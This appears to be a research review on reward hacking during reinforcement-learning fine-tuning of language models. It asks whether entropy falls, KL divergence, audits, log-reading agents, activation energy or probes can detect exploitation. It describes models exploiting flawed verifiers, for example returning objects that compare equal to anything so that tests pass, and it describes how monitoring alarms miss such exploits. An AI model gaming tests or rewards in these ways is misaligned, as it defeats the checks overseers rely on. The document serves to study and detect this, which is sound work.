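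When Khalifa and colleagues removed the exploits from the data used for Qwen2.5-7B, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. They also trained three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Exploitation generally began earlier with more contamination. In Llama-3.2-3B, exploitation reached about 80% in all three cases, so the amount of contamination affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, it leveled off at about 19% with 5% contamination and at 45–52% with 10% or 20%. That difference could reflect a threshold between 5% and 10%, but three contamination levels are too few to distinguish a threshold from a graded response.

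### Growth or a threshold in a setting?

The timing of exploitation looks much more like a rare behavior becoming common than like a threshold being crossed. Onset comes earlier when training samples more responses, when the data already contain the exploit and when the exploit accompanies good answers. Onset also varies between identical runs because the model finds the exploit by chance. The reported onset step depends partly on the cutoff a researcher chooses, since even steady logistic growth eventually passes any such cutoff.

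These experiments could hardly have found the break-even penalty, because most of them used penalties far below it. In Deng and colleagues' runs, passing the tests was worth three points, and the usual KL coefficient was 0.001. By the formula for the optimal policy, an exploit would be favored over failed attempts even if its initial probability were exp(−3,000). GRPO's normalization changes the exact figure but not the conclusion. Exploitation was already favorable on problems the model could not solve, but it was uncertain how soon training would find it.

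Whether an exploit eventually dominates can still depend sharply on a setting. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected exploits from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three reductions kept the exploiting share below 20%, and larger reductions worked better. With a weak KL penalty, even a small reduction should favor correct solutions wherever the model can find them, so the break-even point is at zero reduction. As with J, the sign of the reduction determines which response dominates, while its size mainly affects how quickly this happens.

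*Wrong the Same Way* comes closest to a direct test, because it varied how widely one exploit worked. A small transformer learned 64 multiplication problems, and the verifier accepted one wrong answer to each. At one extreme every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and at the other they all had the same one. The first-order theory predicts that an exploit grows if the weighted share of problems where the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's pass rate. Each problem is weighted by how likely the exploit is on it and how strongly coupled the exploit is there. Since the pass rate rises during training, an exploit can spread at first and later decline.

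Before training, exploits made up 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over problems. After training, they made up 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on one problem and 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. The final share generally rose with the number of problems that accepted the answer, but the experiment showed no sharp boundary. Even when the answer was accepted on every problem, ten runs with different seeds ended between 2% and 56%. Tripling the learning rate made exploitation increase in all ten, so the apparent threshold depends on how the model is trained as well as on the verifier's mistakes.

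## Can a fall in entropy reveal reward exploitation?

Whether a fall in entropy reveals reward exploitation depends on where the reward comes from. If the model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, falling entropy and exploitation are closely tied. If a sound verifier supplies the reward, entropy falls because the model is learning. If a test or judge has a loophole, exploitation can spread while entropy falls, rises or hardly changes.

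### When agreement is the reward

A majority-vote reward directly encourages a model to concentrate probability on one answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that it drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, which amounts to reward hacking if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 60% on each of two problems, and the answer is right on one and wrong on the other. If training raises both probabilities to 99%, the entropy of the answers falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats on each problem, while average accuracy stays at 50%. Entropy falls identically on both problems, so the fall doesn't show which answer is wrong.

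He and colleagues recorded entropy, agreement and accuracy together. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the correct answers. At first the two runs improved about equally on competition problems. Then the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy declined, and entropy fell faster than in the run with correct answers. A trainer can see this difference in speed only by comparing the two runs, which requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy directly.

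When the reward is the negative of token entropy, the entropy curve is the reward curve upside down, so it can't serve as an independent check on the reward. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewards of this type led to repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response led to very short responses instead. Entropy fell in both cases, and response length was a better guide to what had gone wrong.

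Even with these rewards, a model can concentrate its outputs without becoming less accurate. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding responses with a high average log-probability. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On two of the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right. When they trained on 32 problems with a majority-vote reward, agreement quickly approached 100% while accuracy on those problems stayed high.

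In Ding's experiments, policies that were less certain before training were more likely to collapse, so high entropy at that stage is the warning sign. A trainer who waits for low entropy could therefore miss the models most at risk.

### Entropy alarms under a sound verifier

When training uses a verifier, entropy usually falls fastest early on, while accuracy is rising fastest, so an alarm that responds to any large fall would go off in most successful runs.

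Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, proposes a more specific rule: intervene once entropy has stayed below 0.10 nats for about 10 steps. Verma describes a slide from about 0.4 nats to below 0.05 as the most predictive sign of trouble, and says that warning signs on a training dashboard appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The book draws on Verma's own training runs, which used one or a few GPUs.

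In Verma's catalog of failures, this entropy warning applies to collapse, in which the responses become identical and learning stops. The catalog lists other signs for reward exploitation: a flat or rising reward, a growing KL divergence from the starting model, and a falling score from an independent judge. Exploitation is a way of raising the reward, so the reward curve doesn't break when exploitation begins, and the figure of 30 to 100 steps has no clear meaning there.

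Such an alarm would often have gone off in productive runs in the GRPO experiments of Jin and colleagues. In six of their ten settings, the trained model's entropy was below 0.10 nats, yet its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks had more than doubled. An alarm might have been useful for preserving variety, but it would have been misleading as a sign that the models were cheating. Verma calls the thresholds starting points and advises trainers to measure their own.

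Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, reduce false alarms by declaring a collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped improving. They trained a nine-billion-parameter agent to research questions on the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. In a task this long, an early choice can determine which sources the agent ever sees, so a small loss of entropy at each step can remove whole lines of inquiry. But entropy should also fall as the agent learns which searches work and becomes more confident. When they detect a collapse, they return to a checkpoint from before it and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

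The second condition makes the rule better at detecting stalled learning but worse at detecting exploitation. While an exploit is spreading, the measured reward rises, so the rule doesn't trigger. It could trigger once the reward levels off, but by then nearly every response uses the exploit.

### When the test or judge has a loophole

The break-even example in the last section showed that entropy falls if the exploits are less varied than ordinary responses and rises if they are more varied. If they are about equally varied, the policy can switch from ordinary responses to exploits with almost no change in entropy. Few experiments have recorded both entropy and the rate of exploitation during reinforcement learning fine-tuning.

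One that did is *Pessimism's Paradox*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026). They first trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with DPO, using three different strengths of pull toward the starting model. They then trained each version against three small reward models and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured damage as the area under the gap between proxy and true reward, counting only the times when the proxy was higher.

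| DPO strength β | Damage score | Fall in entropy during reward training (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 0.004 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | About 0 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | −0.0025 (a rise) |

Entropy started at about 0.81 to 0.82 nats in all three runs and barely changed. The run with the most measured damage ended with slightly higher entropy. Taken at face value, these results mean an alarm based on entropy would have missed all of the damage.

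However, the damage scores are hard to trust. Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its starting value, and the gap in one run reached −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was near zero. The gap was also negative for most of training, meaning that true reward had grown more than the proxy. With only three runs, the scores would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The paper's summary attributes the damage to low entropy after DPO, but its measurements show almost none of the proposed compression, and its proof implies that entropy should rise with β. The results are weak evidence that exploitation can proceed without a change in entropy, and they provide no support for the claim that low entropy causes it.

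Verma's clearest case of exploitation also shows why a collapse alarm can come too late. A search agent's reward depended on whether its answer was correct, but also on whether the answer matched the retrieved text and whether the agent avoided redundant searches. The last two terms counted even when the answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training score rose to about 0.50. The run did not visibly break down until step 1,302. A warning with the usual lead of 30 to 100 steps would have come after step 1,200, long after the agent had started getting worse.

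Entropy at the start of training is no better a predictor of when exploitation begins. In experiments by Deng and colleagues, changing only the training settings shifted the onset of exploitation, even though the runs started from the same model and so had the same initial entropy.

### What an alarm would mean

Suppose that 10% of training runs involve exploitation, and that an entropy alarm goes off in 80% of those runs and 50% of the others. Out of 100 runs, it goes off in 8 of the 10 with exploitation and 45 of the 90 without. Only 8 of the 53 alarms, or about 15%, occur in runs with exploitation.

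The alarm raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to 15%. The absence of an alarm is a little more informative, since only 2 of the 47 runs without one involve exploitation. But a trainer who investigated only the runs with alarms would look at more than half of all runs and miss a fifth of those that involve exploitation.

A lower false-alarm rate helps much more than a higher detection rate. The next table keeps the same hypothetical 10% and 80%.

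| False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100 runs | Share of alarms due to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 15% |
| 20% | 26 | 31% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 64% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 90% |

Detecting all 10 bad runs at the original false-alarm rate would raise the share only from 15% to 18%.

The answer also depends on how common exploitation is. He et al. found that nearly all of their label-free runs eventually degraded, and that even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. If 90% of such runs fail, the same alarm is right 94% of the time. A trainer who assumed that every long run would fail would be right 90% of the time without measuring anything.

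### Auditing the reward

The most direct alternative is to compare the proxy reward with the true reward on a sample of responses. People or a separate set of tests can check the responses, as long as the results never enter the training reward. This comparison measures exploitation itself, so false alarms come only from sampling error and mistakes in checking.

Auditing a random sample of responses is a good way to catch an exploit as it spreads, but it often misses one that is still very rare. If a quarter of responses use an exploit, a sample of ten will include at least one of them 94% of the time. If 5% do, a sample of 50 will include at least one 92% of the time. If only 1% do, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 300 responses.

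Auditors make errors, so a single flagged response is limited evidence of exploitation. If an auditor wrongly flags 2% of honest responses, a sample of 50 from a completely honest model will contain at least one flag 64% of the time. In CHERRL, an environment with planted loopholes, Wang and colleagues had five people rate how strongly 120 responses showed a known exploit, on a three-point scale. All five agreed on 85 responses, and nearly all the disagreements on the rest were between adjacent ratings. Auditors will probably find responses harder to judge when they haven't been told which exploit to look for.

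A fall in accuracy on held-out problems is another sign, but small tests can easily miss it. In Verma's run, accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. With 500 questions in each test, that fall is about 2.6 times its standard error, but with 36 it is only 0.7 times and looks like noise. Verma reports that one ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

### Distance from the starting model

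Trainers often record the KL divergence from the starting model, which can rise sharply when exploitation begins. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which studies majority-vote rewards, a sudden rise in the KL term and the training reward coincided with a collapse in held-out accuracy. A rise that coincides with the collapse can confirm that something has changed, but it gives no advance warning.

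An alarm based on KL divergence can also miss the change altogether. Verma suggests a limit of about 0.5, but the divergence reached only about 0.11 in the 512-problem runs of He and colleagues, which ended in exploitation. The break-even example showed that a rare exploit can take over with an even smaller change per token.

The opposite error occurs when a model's policy changes a lot because the model has improved. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* examined this with a 0.5-billion-parameter model that plays Wordle. The author recorded games by a faithful policy, then reweighted them by how likely another policy was to make the same guesses. The effective sample size, the fraction of recorded games that still count after reweighting, measures how much the two policies overlap. It was 0.00 for every exploiting policy tested, but it was only 0.03 for the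 honest policy that had improved most, which was also too low to pass the reliability test.

The author then compared exploiting policies with an honest policy whose weights were equally uneven. None of six diagnostics was specific to exploitation. A simpler measure, the share of guesses that the faithful policy would almost never make, looked more promising. This share was at most 5% for the honest policies, 12% for a policy that was merely bad, and 15–16% for the exploiting ones. The author calls this a candidate pattern, not a detector. The study used one seed, and the author created the exploiting policies by imitation after seven attempts to produce them with GRPO failed.

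### Reading the training log

A change in style may be hard to see in one response but obvious when early and late responses are compared. Wang and colleagues built an agent around this idea. It receives the prompts, responses, scoring criteria and proxy scores from a run, but not the clean scores or any information about the planted exploit. It compares early and late training steps, proposes what the exploit might be, measures how common it is and then narrows down when it began.

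They tested the agent on the six CHERRL runs with known exploitation and compared it with general-purpose coding agents and two monitors that read the model's reasoning at fixed training steps. One of the monitors also had access to the scores.

| Detector | Runs with exploitation detected | Total error in dating the onset (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 |
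| Log-reading agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 |
| General coding agents, four versions | 6 of 6 | 198–420 |
| Reasoning monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 in three runs |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 in three runs |

The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the run with the planted format preference, where exploitation grew gradually and the reference date is uncertain by 142 steps. In the other five runs, the average error was under 8 steps.

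These are good results for dating exploitation after the fact. The agent read complete logs after training, so it did not have to decide on partial evidence whether to stop a run. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison cannot give a false-alarm rate. CHERRL also produced two runs without exploitation, which would have been a natural first check for false alarms. Detecting exploitation in all six runs also does not establish a high detection rate, because a detector that misses 39% of such runs would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

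### Signals inside the model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, looked for reward exploitation in the internal activity of language models trained with a reward model of human preferences. They define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its components, and energy loss as the decrease in energy across the network's final layer. Energy loss rose gradually during training, and an excessive rise accompanied reward exploitation.

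Miao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a greater energy loss lowers the upper limit on how relevant a response can be to its prompt. Energy loss is therefore plausibly connected to exploits such as stock phrases that the reward model scores highly whatever the question. But relevance does not necessarily fall when its upper limit does, because the response may already have been well below that limit. Energy loss also rises in ordinary training, so someone must decide how much is excessive. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends the measure for continuous monitoring because it needs only activations that the model computes anyway. The survey also calls the measure reliable, which the theorem does not establish.

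Miao and colleagues reduced exploitation by adding a penalty for energy loss to the reward, and they show theoretically that this penalty can be interpreted as a form of entropy regularization. This suggests that preserving entropy may sometimes help prevent exploitation. It doesn't show that a fall in entropy can detect exploitation, because entropy regularization discourages the policy from concentrating on good responses as well as bad ones.

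In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a warning can appear before exploitation becomes common. They trained coding models with GRPO on tests with three known loopholes. One let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a response as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

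At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of exploits and asked about each one:

- Does this program solve the task?
- Will the tests accept it?
- If it passes without solving the task, how does it do so?

Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of exploits for which all three answers received at least 4. In the main experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, this score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before exploitation reached a sustained rate of 25%.

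The probe score and the exploitation rate both rise during training, so Beigi and colleagues also checked whether the score helps predict later exploitation once the current rate is known. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures. Among those with a current rate below 5%, higher probe scores preceded more exploitation. The rate 20 steps later averaged 5% for low scores, 18% for intermediate scores and 37% for high scores.

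The lead of 40 steps does not measure how often such a warning would be wrong. It comes from averaged curves and a threshold that Beigi and colleagues describe as descriptive, though they report the same order of events at nearby thresholds. They also trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, which scored 0.85 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those scores measure how well the activations predict the graders' ratings, not how well they predict future exploitation. The fixed set consists of exploits the researchers already knew, so the probe may not work for a loophole nobody has noticed.

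Another experiment shows that the probe measures what the model can do more than what it is doing. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests at step 180, exploitation fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The probe score stayed at about 0.73, so using it to detect current exploitation would have produced a false alarm for the rest of that period. When they restored the flawed tests, exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so a trainer who relied on behavior alone would have underestimated the risk of exploitation returning.

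### What a threshold would add

If exploitation began at a real threshold, a trainer might be able to calculate how far a run is from it. In the break-even example, the critical value of the KL penalty β is 1/ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the exploit's initial share of responses. This gives 0.109 for an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 and 0.054 for one that starts at one in 100 million. A trainer could therefore estimate the dangerous range of penalties from a very rough guess at the exploit's rarity.

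This would help with choosing a penalty before training. It would help less with a run whose penalty is already far below the threshold, because the distance to the threshold doesn't show when the model will find the exploit.

The phase-transition view also suggests looking for slower recovery from small disturbances. Truong and Truong dispute that a sudden collapse gives such a warning, although their own equations predict one. For exploitation, the answer depends on the kind of threshold. Let q be the exploiting share in the break-even example, z its log-odds and z₀ the log-odds at the start. Under an ordinary policy gradient with step size η, the log-odds change at a rate proportional to

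ηq(1 − q)[1 − β(z − z₀)]

They settle where the bracket is zero, and a small disturbance dies away at a rate proportional to ηβq(1 − q). The factor q(1 − q) is largest when half the responses are exploits, which is the break-even point. For an exploit that starts at one in a million responses, the return time falls from 474 units at β = 0.10 to 75 at 0.08 and 56 at the break-even value of 0.072. Recovery gets faster as β falls toward this threshold, so a trainer watching for slower recovery would get no warning.

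By contrast, learning does slow near the threshold for a verifier that makes random errors, as the verifier's advantage over chance, J, goes to zero. Rad and colleagues measured smaller gains in accuracy as J fell. But an exploit is not a random error, and it can leave J high until it has already spread. Slow learning also has many other causes, including problems that are too hard for the model.

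Ding came closest to testing whether distance to a threshold can forecast exploitation, but studied label-free collapse instead. The predictions ranked runs by risk but did no better than guessing that every run would collapse. Nobody seems to have tried the corresponding recovery test for exploitation, which would involve disturbing a model slightly at several settings and measuring whether it takes longer to recover before exploitation takes over.
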